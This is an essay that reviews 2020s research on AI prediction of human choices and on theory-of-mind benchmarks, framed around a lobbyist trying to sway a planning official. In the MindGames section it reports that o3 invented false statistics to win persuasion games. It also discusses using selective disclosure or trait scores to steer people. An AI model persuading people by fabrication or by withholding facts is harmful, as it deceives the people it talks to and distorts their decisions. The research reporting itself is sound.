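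An insurer or a pollster can rely on correlations without knowing their causes, as long as conditions stay the same. A persuader has more need to know the causes, because he intends to change the conditions. Suppose a model has learned that a planner refuses every application from a certain developer, and her real reason is that this developer never submits a noise survey. The model's forecasts will be right until a lobbyist acts on them by applying under another company's name. If the new application also lacks a noise survey, the planner will still refuse it.

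Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, found such a gap when they asked twelve language models to choose between standard and premium versions of products such as jam. On average, the models chose the premium version more than twice as often when the prompt framed the purchase as an indulgence as when it framed it as a practical matter. Such cues move people in the same direction. The study tested the theory that people respond this way because an indulgent frame makes them care less about price and more about quality. Only 26% of model-cue combinations showed both changes. A shopkeeper who used such a model to predict customers' choices might therefore pick the right slogan but badly misjudge the effect of a discount.

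### Chiron

In November 2026, Ye, Huo and colleagues, in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, introduced Chiron, which learns from questionnaires, essays, social media posts and social science experiments. The data for training and testing contain 288,307 records of individuals, some of them synthetic, with 1.4 million separate answers or choices. The researchers started from Qwen3.6, an open Chinese language model, and trained it for three things at once:

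1. Measuring traits. The model reads what a person has written or answered and scores the person on 109 traits, such as anxiety and conscientiousness. Training shrinks the squared difference between these scores and reference scores, many of which come from the person's own questionnaire.
2. Predicting individuals. The researchers hide some of a person's answers, and the model learns to predict them from the rest.
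3. Simulating groups. Published experiments rarely include each participant's answers, so the researchers constructed artificial participants whose answers reproduce the published averages, spreads and effects. The model learns to generate answers with the same variety.

Training minimises a weighted sum of the three errors, where the first has a weight of 8 and the others have a weight of 1 each. The model uses the same internal summary of a person to measure traits and predict answers, so training on one task can improve the other.

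Chiron correctly predicted an average of 50.4% of the hidden answers across 29 domains. Given the same information, three leading general models, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, predicted between 39.3% and 41.8%. Chiron's lead was much smaller in four domains left out of its prediction training, where it scored 39.1% and the best rival scored 37.0%. Most of the 29 domains consist of personality and attitude questionnaires, so "behaviour" here mainly means answering survey questions. The 50.4% average is also hard to compare with Park and colleagues' 69%, because the questions and the number of possible answers differ.

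When Chiron inferred traits from people's writing, its scores correlated with their self-reports at 0.39 on average, compared with 0.32 to 0.35 for the alternatives. A correlation of 0.39 accounts for about 15% of the variation between people (0.39² ≈ 0.15). If traits follow a bell-shaped distribution, about 63 of every 100 people the model places in the more anxious half belong there, compared with 50 if it guessed at random.

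Someone with 10,000 names and a message that works on anxious people could send it to the 5,000 with the higher scores. That would reach about 3,150 of the 5,000 most anxious (0.63 × 5,000), compared with 2,500 if the recipients were picked at random. A prediction about any one person would still be wrong more than a third of the time. A plan that needs several correct predictions in a row is much less likely to work. If each prediction has a 50.4% chance of being right, independently of the others, all five in a series will be right about 3% of the time (0.504⁵ ≈ 0.03). Anyone steering a person through several decisions would therefore have to watch what the person did and adjust along the way.

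### One person in several tasks and in conversation

A persuader usually knows how an official behaves in some situations and wants to predict what she will do in another. Centaur's data could not show whether that is possible, because they do not link the same person's behaviour across experiments. Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, therefore collected 261,551 decisions from 591 people, each of whom did up to six of twelve tasks. The tasks included learning which of two options pays better, choosing between safe and risky gambles, classifying objects, and dividing money with others. Their model predicts a participant's choices in one task from that person's choices in another.

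People's habits carried over weakly between categories of task. When Cross-Centaur predicted choices about risk and delay from a participant's record in a different category, it gave the actual choice a typical probability of 49%, compared with 45% for Centaur and 48% for Qwen3-14B, an ordinary language model. Checks with altered prompts confirmed that the improvement depended on the participant's own record.

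People often say what they are going to do, and *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models predict people's choices from dialogue and from earlier choices. In the study, 42 Chinese students played a game of trust with five chatbots, each with a different personality. In each of six rounds, the student and the chatbot could talk before both chose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each earned 2 points, and if both defected, neither earned anything. If only one defected, the defector earned 3 points and the other earned nothing. Eight language models then predicted the students' choices from the record of earlier choices, the dialogue, or both.

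Students' past choices predicted their behavior better than the dialogue did. Given one round in which a student cooperated and one in which a student defected, predictions from past choices correctly identified which was which 80% of the time, compared with 70% for predictions from dialogue alone. Adding the dialogue to the past choices did not detectably improve the predictions. Forecasts of court rulings and legislative votes can draw on similar records of past decisions.

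The reason appears when the rounds with a promise or other stated intention are split by what happened next:

| Rounds with a stated decision | Accuracy without the current dialogue | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Student kept to it (470 rounds) | 76% | 95% |
| Student broke it (176 rounds) | 65% | 17% |
| All (646 rounds) | 73% | 74% |

The models relied too heavily on what students said they would do. When students in that game announced a choice before making it, the models estimated a 69% chance that they would follow through, but only 40% did. When Zhang and colleagues gave the models a list of what each student had said and then done in earlier rounds, the estimate for these cases fell to 40%.

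The models also missed the effect of the chatbot's personality. Students cooperated in 70.6% of rounds with the agreeable chatbot and 54.5% with the extraverted one, but the models predicted 64.5% and 63.1%. This is a serious weakness for a persuader, who needs to know how someone will respond to him in particular. The predictors were fairly small open models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so stronger systems may do better.

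### Life outcomes

All these tests involve predicting answers and choices a few minutes or weeks away. Events years ahead are much harder to predict. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams of researchers tried to predict six outcomes for American children and their families when the children were 15, including school grades, material hardship and eviction. The teams had data on 4,242 families, with almost 13,000 variables collected between the child's birth and age nine, and could use any method they liked. The sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues published the results in 2020.

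The organisers scored each forecast by how much it reduced the squared error compared with predicting the average for every family. The best forecasts reduced it by about 20% for grades and hardship and by about 5% for the other four outcomes. The typical error is the square root of the squared error, so it fell by only about 11% for grades and hardship (√0.80 ≈ 0.89) and by less than 3% for the others. A simple statistical model with four predictors did almost as well as the best forecasts.

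When Ian Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed some of the families, they traced part of the error to events after the ninth year and to circumstances the surveys had not covered. Better algorithms cannot recover information missing from the data, but richer data can help. Life2vec, a model that Danish researchers published in 2023, processes the jobs, incomes and diagnoses in national registers as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. It outperformed life tables and rival machine-learning methods at predicting which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. However, death at that age often follows recorded illness, whereas an eviction may follow an unrecorded quarrel with a landlord.

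### Predicting the average effect of a message

Forecasts of groups are more accurate than forecasts of individuals, because individual differences largely cancel out. If answers on a 0-to-100 scale have a standard deviation of about 25 points, the average answer of 1,000 randomly chosen people will typically be within a point of the population's average (25 ÷ √1,000 ≈ 0.8).

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, tested whether a model can forecast how a treatment changes such averages. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments with 119,330 American participants and 469 measured effects. For each experiment, GPT-4 simulated the answers of a representative sample of Americans who had read one text or another, and the researchers took the difference between the groups' average answers as the predicted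 effect. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, at 0.85 in an earlier working paper on nearly the same collection. The predictions were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. The correlation stayed high for studies that appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not just remembering results. It was lower in 15 "megastudies", which test many treatments side by side, but still comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts.

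Other kinds of experiment support the same conclusion. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) built a system to predict the results of 276 field experiments, and *The AI interviewer* reports that it was about 78% accurate. Chiron correctly predicted the direction of 38 of 42 effects (90.5%) from studies outside its training data, while competing systems got between 33 and 35 right.

The predicted effects were usually too large. A high correlation can hide this error. If a forecaster predicts effects of 4, 8 and 12 points and the real ones are 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is four times too large. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, predictions made with the richest information about participants correlated with the real effects at 0.92 but typically overstated them almost fivefold. Predictions made with demographic information alone overstated the effects eightfold.

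One reason simulations overstate effects is that simulated people are too alike. Suppose a message moves average support from 50 to 52, and answers have a standard deviation (SD) of 20 points. The effect is 2 ÷ 20 = 0.1 SD. If the simulated answers have an SD of only 5 points, the same shift becomes 0.4 SD. A small difference may then also look statistically significant when the difference among real people is indistinguishable from zero. Ye and colleagues found that Chiron correctly reported no significant effect in 14 comparisons, while the alternatives did so in only 2 to 5. However, Chiron detected only 20 of the real effects, compared with 29 to 31 for the alternatives.

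Models are also worse at predicting how responses differ between people than at predicting the average response. *The AI interviewer* describes a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of main effects but only 47% of interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another, as when a message persuades engineers but annoys lawyers. It is therefore easier for a model to predict which letter works best for planners in general than for each individual planner.

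### Why the average can be enough

A lobbyist may only need to know which letter works best on planners in general, even if he can't tell which planners it will persuade. Suppose 1,000 planners are each deciding on an application for a data centre, and 40% would approve it after a letter about jobs and 42% after a letter about drainage. The best forecast for any one planner is refusal, whichever letter she gets, and it will be wrong about four times in ten. But sending all of them the drainage letter would bring 420 approvals, 20 more than the jobs letter.

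He does not need a perfect forecast of the averages either. If he chose a letter by coin toss, he could expect 410 approvals. With a model that picks the better letter 80% of the time, he could expect 0.8 × 420 + 0.2 × 400 = 416. If the model predicted a gap of ten points instead of two, he would still pick the same letter, but he might spend far more on the campaign than it is worth.

The lobbyist could run an experiment to find the better letter, but he would have to send each letter to about 9,500 planners to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference at the usual level of significance. A company with millions of customers can run trials of that size every week, so it has little need for a model's forecast. A lobbyist with only 1,000 planners to write to can't, so even a mediocre forecast may be the best evidence he can get.

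The advantage shrinks when fewer people matter to the outcome. If the project depends on one planner and he knows nothing specific about her, choosing the right letter raises his chance of approval from 40% to 42%. To do much better, he has to learn something about her, such as her belief that the site floods, and work out what would change her mind.

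## Theory-of-mind tests based on stories and questions

To change a decision-maker's mind, a persuader usually has to work out what that person believes. Psychologists have measured this skill since the 1980s by telling people a short story and asking what a character thinks or will do. Researchers have given language models the same tests and then written harder ones.

### What the questions measure

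In the best-known false-belief task, Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. Respondents are asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. Someone who reports where the marble is will say the box, so the task tests whether a respondent can distinguish Sally's belief from the facts. Children usually start to pass at about age four.

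Higher-order questions ask what one person thinks another person believes. Suppose Amy and Ben put a cake in the cupboard together. Ben goes out, and Amy moves the cake to the fridge without noticing that he is watching through the window. A second-order question asks where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is. The answer is the cupboard, because Amy doesn't know that Ben saw her move it. The cake is in the fridge and both of them know it, so a respondent who loses track of whose view the question concerns will say the fridge. A third-order question would ask where Carol thinks Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is.

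The Strange Stories, which the psychologist Francesca Happé published in 1994, test whether a respondent understands why people say things that are ironic, tactful or meant to mislead. *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?* (Babarczy, Lukács and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a story in which an army captures an enemy soldier and asks where his side's tanks are. His captors expect him to lie, but he truthfully says the tanks are in the mountains. The model must explain why he said this. An answer earns two points if it explains that he expects his captors to disbelieve him and search elsewhere. It earns one if it mentions only that he wants to mislead them or save the tanks, and none if it says he was scared.

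Faux pas tests describe someone who unintentionally says something hurtful. For example, a guest might tell his host that the painting in her hall is hideous, not knowing that her daughter painted it. The respondent has to recognize that the remark would hurt the host and that the guest did not know it would.

### The early dispute

The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave eleven language models 40 false-belief tasks, along with control versions in which the character's belief was true. According to Babarczy and colleagues, the oldest models solved none of the tasks, GPT-3.5 solved about 20%, and GPT-4 solved 75%, roughly the same as six-year-olds in earlier studies. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning language.

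In 2023 Tomer Ullman made small changes to the stories, such as making the container transparent so that the character could see what was inside, and models of the GPT-3 generation did much worse. He concluded that they were probably not using theory of mind.

In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on many of them, including the Strange Stories, but was weaker at detecting a faux pas. Follow-up tests suggested that Llama 2's apparent skill at detecting a faux pas came from a tendency to assume characters were ignorant, whether or not they were.

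Street, Siy and colleagues at Google then tested reasoning about more deeply nested mental states in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2026). They wrote seven new stories with true-or-false statements about them, and asked each of 29,259 people in Britain to judge one statement. GPT-4 matched the adults overall and beat them on sixth-order statements, though there were only 14 of those.

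Newer models handle Ullman's altered stories much better, but they may have seen them in training because the stories are public. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) therefore wrote new stories with the same kinds of changes for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They found that models trained to reason before answering, such as GPT-5, coped with these changes more consistently than models that answer immediately. They think the reasoning models have become more reliable at finding the right answer without acquiring a new kind of theory of mind.

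### Newer models on a wider range of tests

Babarczy and colleagues compared five models with 30 students on the Strange Stories and related stories about animals and physical events. GPT-4o did about as well as the students, while GPT-3.5 and three smaller models did clearly worse. The researchers also removed helpful hints from the stories, such as the sentence explaining that the captors expect a lie. This lowered the three smaller models' scores much more than the students'. When the researchers instead added irrelevant facts, such as the prisoner's concussion, the students' scores fell significantly but GPT-4o's did not. However, only about ten students read each version, and the difference between the students' and GPT-4o's changes in score could be due to chance.

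The original stories no longer distinguish between strong models. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) compared the wording of answers to eight Strange Stories. In the data it used, GPT-4 gave 119 correct answers out of 120, while people gave 295 out of 400. GPT-5 got all 120 right.

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) therefore assembled 46 kinds of task, with more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English. It tested 22 models, and the best of them, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, scored above 80% overall. Most models scored between 80% and 95% on questions about emotions, desires and non-literal language. On questions about what another person can see or otherwise perceive, the median was only about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This suggests that models were making the same mistake repeatedly, perhaps by describing the scene from the wrong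 position. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, which may have lowered their scores on these questions in particular.

Scores varied widely even within one category. Models averaged about 95% on stories about a character with several desires, but about 60% on a task testing whether they understand that people's tastes differ. A persuader who assumes that the planner wants what most people want would make the same mistake.

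### Right answers from a wrong picture

Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model that predicts Bob will look in the box is right about Bob's belief. It may still be wrong about what Bob thinks Alice believes, and asking only where Bob will look would not reveal the error.

*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) looked for such errors by asking models to list every relevant belief of every character in 895 stories. It scored the lists with F1, which is high only if the model finds most of the beliefs in a reference list and adds few others. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 61.6%, although it answered 80.7% of ordinary questions about the same stories correctly. Gemma 3 27B came second at listing beliefs but last of nine at answering the questions. Models were better at extracting the facts of a story than at working out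 which characters knew them. In some cases a model answered every question correctly but credited an absent character with knowing what had happened.

The exact scores depend on how the researchers marked the lists. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the reference lists, and GPT-5 judged which beliefs matched. When Bawatneh and colleagues used a different judge, scores rose by 14 to 19 points, though the models' ranking changed little.

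A persuader has to infer people's beliefs from their actions and predict their actions from their beliefs. For example, he infers from the planner's refusal that she thinks the site floods, then uses that belief to predict what she will do once she has read the drainage report. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model's inferences about beliefs were consistent with its predictions of actions.

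In their first study, a man called Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. GPT-4o had to use what Jason likes and what he believes is in each container to predict which one he would open. The researchers tested all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents. GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with a formula for a rational person who weighs what he wants and believes against the effort of walking. The test was fairly easy, since the formula predicts that Jason will open the nearby box in 85% of cases.

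The second study had the same structure but a different story. The character chooses between a film starting in 5 minutes and one starting in 90, rather than between two containers, and he likes or dislikes action and romance rather than fruit. A model applying one general theory should give matching answers in both stories, but GPT-4o's predictions correlated at only 0.48. When it inferred the character's beliefs and desires from his choice, its answers across the two stories correlated at 0.78 for beliefs but 0.18 for desires.

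In the third study, Muchovej and colleagues had GPT-4o infer the beliefs and desires behind a choice, then checked whether it would predict the same choice from them. Often it did not. A persuader with this fault could correctly identify why the planner refused and still choose an argument that, given those reasons, should not persuade her.

Muchovej and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, in November 2024, and newer models may do better. They also expected near-perfect consistency from it without checking how consistent people are. Walking 50 steps and waiting 85 minutes are different kinds of inconvenience, so people's answers to the two stories might not match perfectly either.

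### Questions that really need several steps

Many questions that look higher-order can be answered without higher-order reasoning. If Amy had seen Ben watching her move the cake, both would know where it was, and Amy would know that Ben knew. The question about what Amy thinks Ben thinks would have the same wording as before, but knowing where Amy moved the cake would be enough to answer it.

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns this observation into a measure. For each step in a question, the paper identifies the last event that settles it. The number of different events is the question's effective order. When Ben watches in secret, the move settles what Amy thinks, but what she thinks Ben thinks was settled earlier, when they put the cake away together, so the effective order is two. When Amy sees him watching, the move settles both steps, so the effective order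 is one.

By this measure, older tests are much easier than their stated orders suggest. In Hi-ToM, a widely used benchmark, only 3 of 120 fourth-order questions had an effective order of four. For 85% of the fourth-order questions, the right answer was also the object's real location or the answer to a simpler question. None of Street and colleagues' statements above their third order had full effective order, and the highest effective order in the set was three. Even their sixth-order statements contained only three or four nested mental states, because Street and colleagues count the respondent's own thinking and every verb for a mental state, including verbs that are side by side rather than nested.

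You and colleagues then built a benchmark with 1,000 certified questions, in which every step depends on a different event, and 800 controls that allow shortcuts. The models had to write their own answers. Twenty Chinese adults answered questions on three of the stories. These are the percentages correct on certified questions when models answered directly:

| | First order | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
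|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| People | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |

GPT-6 Sol outperformed people at every order except the third, where they did about equally well. But people could not reread the stories while answering, so some of their errors were probably memory failures.

Reasoning helped the models a good deal. With a prompt to think step by step, GPT-6 Sol answered 59.4% of the full set of 1,800 questions correctly and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 59.1%. Using a tracing method called HopTrace, You and colleagues raised these scores to 71.2% and 70.4%. The model reads the story once and records who saw each event and who knew that they had seen it. An ordinary computer program then looks up the event that settles each step. On certified questions about the stories in prose form,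 HopTrace raised GPT-6 Sol's score from 58.0% to 78.4% and Claude Opus 5.5's from 59.6% to 76.8%.

The models did much better on the deepest questions with extended thinking, a setting that lets them reason at length before answering. With it, four models averaged 60.5% on fourth-order questions and 57.9% on fifth-order questions, compared with about 20% and 22% when they answered directly. Combining extended thinking with tracing raised the averages to 83.2% and 85.8%.

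The answer format mattered even more for Claude Opus 5.5. Its score on the prose stories rose from 34.0% to 92.4% when it could choose from seven options, while GPT-6 Sol's rose only from 55.4% to 58.3%. Options can help a model eliminate wrong answers or give it other clues. A high score on a multiple-choice test may therefore be a poor measure of how well a model can work out what someone believes without being given options.

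### Keeping track of who heard what

An adviser to several officials has to remember which of them heard what. Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues tested this skill in AI models in 2023 with FANToM, a set of written conversations that people join and leave. Under the strictest score, a model gets credit for a set of questions only if it correctly answers every question about what the participants know and believe. GPT-4 scored 12.3% that year. In a later re-run on a fifth of the sets, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4% and three other leading models passed 60%.

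People's score is usually given as 87.5%. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe this as an average over single questions and say that people score noticeably lower on the strict measure. If they are right, the gap between people and the newest models is less than 20 points.

In the re-run, some models assumed that a latecomer knew what the others had said before he arrived. They also did worse when they had to list everyone who knew a fact than when they chose between two descriptions of one person's belief.

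Yi and colleagues argue that much of the difficulty in story-based tests is keeping track of events and who saw or heard them. They had GPT-4o translate each story into a list of events, and a program used the list to record what each person had seen and heard. GPT-4o then answered the questions using this record. On questions about people's actions in a house, its accuracy rose from 61.4% to 88.3%, while humans scored 82.5%. On stories with several people acting and talking, it rose from 41.8% to 88.8%, while humans scored 93.5%.

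Incorrect records did not explain all of the model's errors. Of 40 remaining errors that the researchers examined, 27 occurred even though the record was correct. In one story, Karen sees chips in the microwave and leaves them there, and the model wrongly infers that she was looking for chips.

### Training data, shortcuts and answer keys

Sceptics object that the tests may be in a model's training data. The Sally story appears in textbooks and research papers, and Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Sally-Anne* that a model can use the familiar structure of such stories without reasoning about anyone's mind. They tested models with a game that has no standard story. Two models, each playing someone with a given profession, try to pick the same word from a list without communicating. If only one player knows the other's profession, that player should pick the word that suits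 the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated this way in almost every game, while most of the other 13 models did so in only 20% to 30%.

Memorisation is unlikely to fully explain the models' success, since several also do well on new stories. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, found further evidence inside Qwen2.5-14B. They ran the model on pairs of stories and swapped the outputs of its attention heads, small components that pass information between words, between them. One group of heads signals that a record no longer matches the world, and a later group retrieves the answer. Much the same heads produced the mismatch signal whether the outdated record was a person's belief, a photograph taken before an object moved, or a copy of a list in a computer program. Adding the signal from the photograph stories to the belief stories shifted the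 model's answers about as strongly as the belief signal did.

This suggests that the model solves false-belief tasks partly by keeping track of outdated information in general. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether it also has a mechanism specific to beliefs. People appear to have one, since a region of the brain responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. A persuader could use either mechanism, as long as it correctly identifies what the planner has missed.

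General mechanisms can still fail on unfamiliar stories. In an experiment cited by Sahin and colleagues, Melanie Sclar's team used a program to search for stories that were difficult for models. GPT-4o answered 9% of the questions about these stories correctly, and Llama 3.1 70B answered none correctly. Because such a search finds a model's worst cases, these scores do not measure how often the model would fail in ordinary use.

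Some low scores reflect faults in the answer key. Hi-ToM contains two copies of each question, and You and colleagues found that the copies had different official answers for 138 of its 600 questions. In a FANToM conversation, Collin greets Nina as Elena, who was there when he described his family's New Year tradition. A model answered that Collin believes Nina knows about the tradition, which is reasonable if he has mistaken her for Elena, but the official answer is that he believes she does not. Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers with one another because a model might have a coherent theory of mind unlike a person's, which scoring against human answers would miss.

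People use shortcuts too. At fourth order, participants in You and colleagues' study answered 41.7% of the controls correctly but only 6.7% of the certified questions. Strachan and colleagues found that adults also sometimes fail altered versions of false-belief tasks. So relying on shortcuts does not distinguish models from people, and human skill at these tests may be less impressive than it looks. But people and models may use different shortcuts, and one that works for colleagues who have shared an office for years may fail for a chatbot that knows them only from their emails.

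### What a pass or a failure means for persuasion

A model that passes these tests can work out what a character believes when the story includes every relevant fact. A persuader has no such account of the planner and must find out for himself that the engineers' report never reached her, though a system that can read her office's correspondence might have much of the information it needs. He must then decide what to tell her. The game MindGames tests that skill, but these stories do not.

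Failing fourth-order questions matters little for most persuasion. The participants who got 6.7% of them right presumably persuade their friends and colleagues often. To win over the planner, a lobbyist needs to know that she thinks the site floods, and perhaps that she thinks he is hiding something. Deeper nesting of beliefs is more likely to matter in a negotiation between several parties who keep secrets from one another.

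Losing track of who knows what is a more serious fault. A chatbot that advises a whole planning department might mention a confidential remark to the wrong person, or answer an objection that the planner has never heard. Its developers could reduce such errors by adding a program that records who knows what, as both You and Yi did, so testing a model on its own can underestimate what a system built around it can do.

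## Theory-of-mind tests in live interaction

Researchers can test planning theory of mind, an idea that the psychologist Mark Ho and colleagues set out in 2022, only by letting a model interact with someone whose beliefs it can change. A correct answer about Sally's marble does not show this skill, because someone could predict that she will look in the basket just by knowing that people look for things where they last saw them, without thinking about her beliefs. That rule does not help someone who wants Sally to look in the box. That person has to know that she searches where she believes the marble is, and that telling her the marble was moved would change her belief. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) therefore proposes testing whether a model can track a partner's state of mind during an interaction and use it in its next reply.

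### A game of selective disclosure

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a game called MindGames. A persuader and a target chat about three policy proposals before the target chooses one. Each proposal increases, decreases or does not affect each of three things, so there are nine facts about the proposals. The persuader knows all nine, but the target is missing four. The two players also have different values. The persuader wins if the target chooses the persuader's favourite proposal.

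The game below follows the paper's worked example, with invented values where the example gives none. The proposals affect the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The target likes all three. The persuader likes speed, dislikes public trust and is indifferent to safety, and so wants proposal A.

| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust | Score on what the target knows | Score on all the facts |
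|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1 (unknown to target) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | +1 (unknown to target) | +1 (unknown to target) | 0 | 2 |
| C | −1 (unknown to target) | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0 |

The target initially prefers C. To win, the persuader must disclose that A speeds up development and that C makes models less safe. As far as the target knows, A then scores 1 and the others score 0. Disclosing only one of these facts produces a tie, and in a tie the target keeps its earlier choice. If the persuader discloses everything, the target learns that B increases both speed and trust, and chooses B.

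In the "revealed" condition, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, so a single message could win the game. In the "hidden" condition, the persuader had to ask the target for this information. If this target had disliked fast development, the same two facts would not have persuaded it.

Disclosing facts at random rarely works. To win, a persuader must disclose two of the nine facts and avoid two others, while the remaining five make no difference. A persuader who makes six random disclosures, possibly repeating some, has a (7/9)⁶ ≈ 22% chance of avoiding both harmful facts. If he avoids them, he has a 34% chance of having disclosed both necessary ones. He therefore wins about 7.5% of games (0.22 × 0.34), and any other number of disclosures lowers his chance. Moore and colleagues rounded this up to 10% for their first experiment.

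### Persuading a bot and persuading people

The target in the first experiment was a program that chose the proposal that scored best on the information it had. It treated whatever the persuader disclosed as true, answered questions accurately, and gave no information unless asked. Charm and rhetoric had no effect on it. The persuaders were OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and 124 people the team had recruited for an earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025). The model and the human group each played about 200 games in each condition.

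In the second experiment, people replaced the program. They received a set of values to play by and could earn a dollar for choosing the proposal that suited those values best. In the third, the targets were people with their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey beforehand. These are the shares of games that persuaders won:

| Target | Condition | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
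| Program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Program | Revealed | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People with assigned values | Revealed | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| People with their own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% |

When the target was the program, o3 did no better than chance if it had to find out what the target knew and wanted, but far better than people if it could see this information. When the targets were people, o3 did at least as well as human persuaders whether or not it could see this information, although its leads in the two conditions where the information was hidden could be due to chance.

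The conversations show how o3 lost to the program. In the hidden condition, people asked an average of 6.1 questions per game and disclosed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 questions and disclosed 5.3 facts. In one game, o3 opened by praising proposal A for speeding up development and raising public trust. It repeated this twice before asking what the target thought of these effects, and learned that the target disliked both. Later it claimed, without any basis in the game's rules, that A's effect on safety was several times larger than the others, and the program ignored this claim.

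People were far from perfect at this game too, and while some won every time, others never won. Participants did no better when they could see the target's values and knowledge, perhaps because they found the instructions hard to follow or struggled to keep track of up to 17 pieces of information.

### Can a persuader succeed without modelling the target?

Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade people without planning theory of mind, and the evidence for this is fairly strong. In the second experiment's hidden condition, o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game and disclosed 4.4 facts, much the same approach that had failed against the program. The researchers also worked out what the program would have chosen after each of these conversations. Both o3 and the human persuaders would have persuaded it in only 2% of games, so the humans were not relying on carefully chosen disclosures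 either.

People were easier to persuade than the program for several reasons. They volunteered what they cared about, for example by asking which option was best for the environment. They could break a tie in the persuader's favour, which the program never did. Persuaders could also change how much people valued each effect, or add claims of their own.

Some of o3's claims were false or at least unfounded. In a conversation from the third experiment, o3 promoted its preferred ocean energy plan by telling the target that the plan would raise local biodiversity by over 20%, pay towns a 2% royalty and raise coastal incomes by about 12% within five years. The game specified only whether each plan would increase, decrease or not affect energy production, marine ecosystems and the coastal economy. The target chose o3's plan, but winning this way is closer to deception than to the selective truth-telling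 the game was designed to test.

The targets in the second experiment made reasonable choices with the information they had. They never chose a proposal that suited their assigned values less well than the program's choice on the same information, and in 19% of games they chose a better one. But the game is designed so that the persuader's favourite is never the target's best option, so everyone who was persuaded would have chosen something else with all nine facts. Similarly, a lobbyist could leave a planner satisfied with her decision by withholding the one report that would have changed it.

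Whether o3 lacks a causal understanding of other minds is less clear. Moore and colleagues suggest that it relies on associations between cues and persuasive moves, whereas people can also reason about how beliefs and desires cause actions. But when o3 could see the target's values and knowledge, it won 65% of games against the program, so it could often work out which facts would change the target's choice. Its main weakness was finding out what the target valued and knew.

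The team's 2025 study supports this narrower diagnosis. It tested an earlier model, o1-preview, which won 78% of games in the revealed condition but did not clearly beat chance in the hidden one. o1-preview disclosed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, while people disclosed 0.5. A hint that it might want to ask about the target's preferences did not help. Its success in the hidden condition rose from about 20% to 60% when the researchers showed it an example of a winning game, and to 80% when they made it choose on each turn between asking a question and disclosing a fact. Each variant had only 20 games, but the gains are too large to dismiss. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, improved only with the forced choice, and models without reasoning training did not improve.

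A developer could build the same forced choice into a lobbying system. The system might then question a guarded official before making its case, even if the underlying model would not do so on its own.

Unlike most people, the program also gave no unprompted hints about what it wanted. Language models learn from text in which people drop such hints, so a model might handle an ordinary conversation well and still fail with a partner that offers none. The program relied on GPT-4o to recognise disclosures and questions. In a check of 74 messages, GPT-4o missed 8 of the 34 that a human reader counted as disclosures. These misses would have made both o3 and the human persuaders lose some games.

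The results with human targets rest on few games. Moore and colleagues excluded games in which the target's first choice did not fit the assigned or estimated values, since the game only works if the target starts with the expected choice. This left 184 of 413 games in the second experiment and 146 of 422 in the third. The 94% in the table is 17 wins in 18 games, after they excluded 65 other completed games. When they put the excluded games back, o3's lead over human persuaders remained in the revealed condition and became statistically clear in the third experiment's hidden condition. However, the benefit o3 got from seeing the target's values was no longer clear.

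OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and there seem to be no published results for newer models on this game, so o3's 6% is poor evidence about the models of late 2026. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* also found weaknesses in interaction, using a game in which players give hints that a teammate should understand and an eavesdropper should not. Language models did worse than people and simple word-matching programs on key measures. On variants of two classic psychology experiments within the game, reasoning models did significantly worse than older models.

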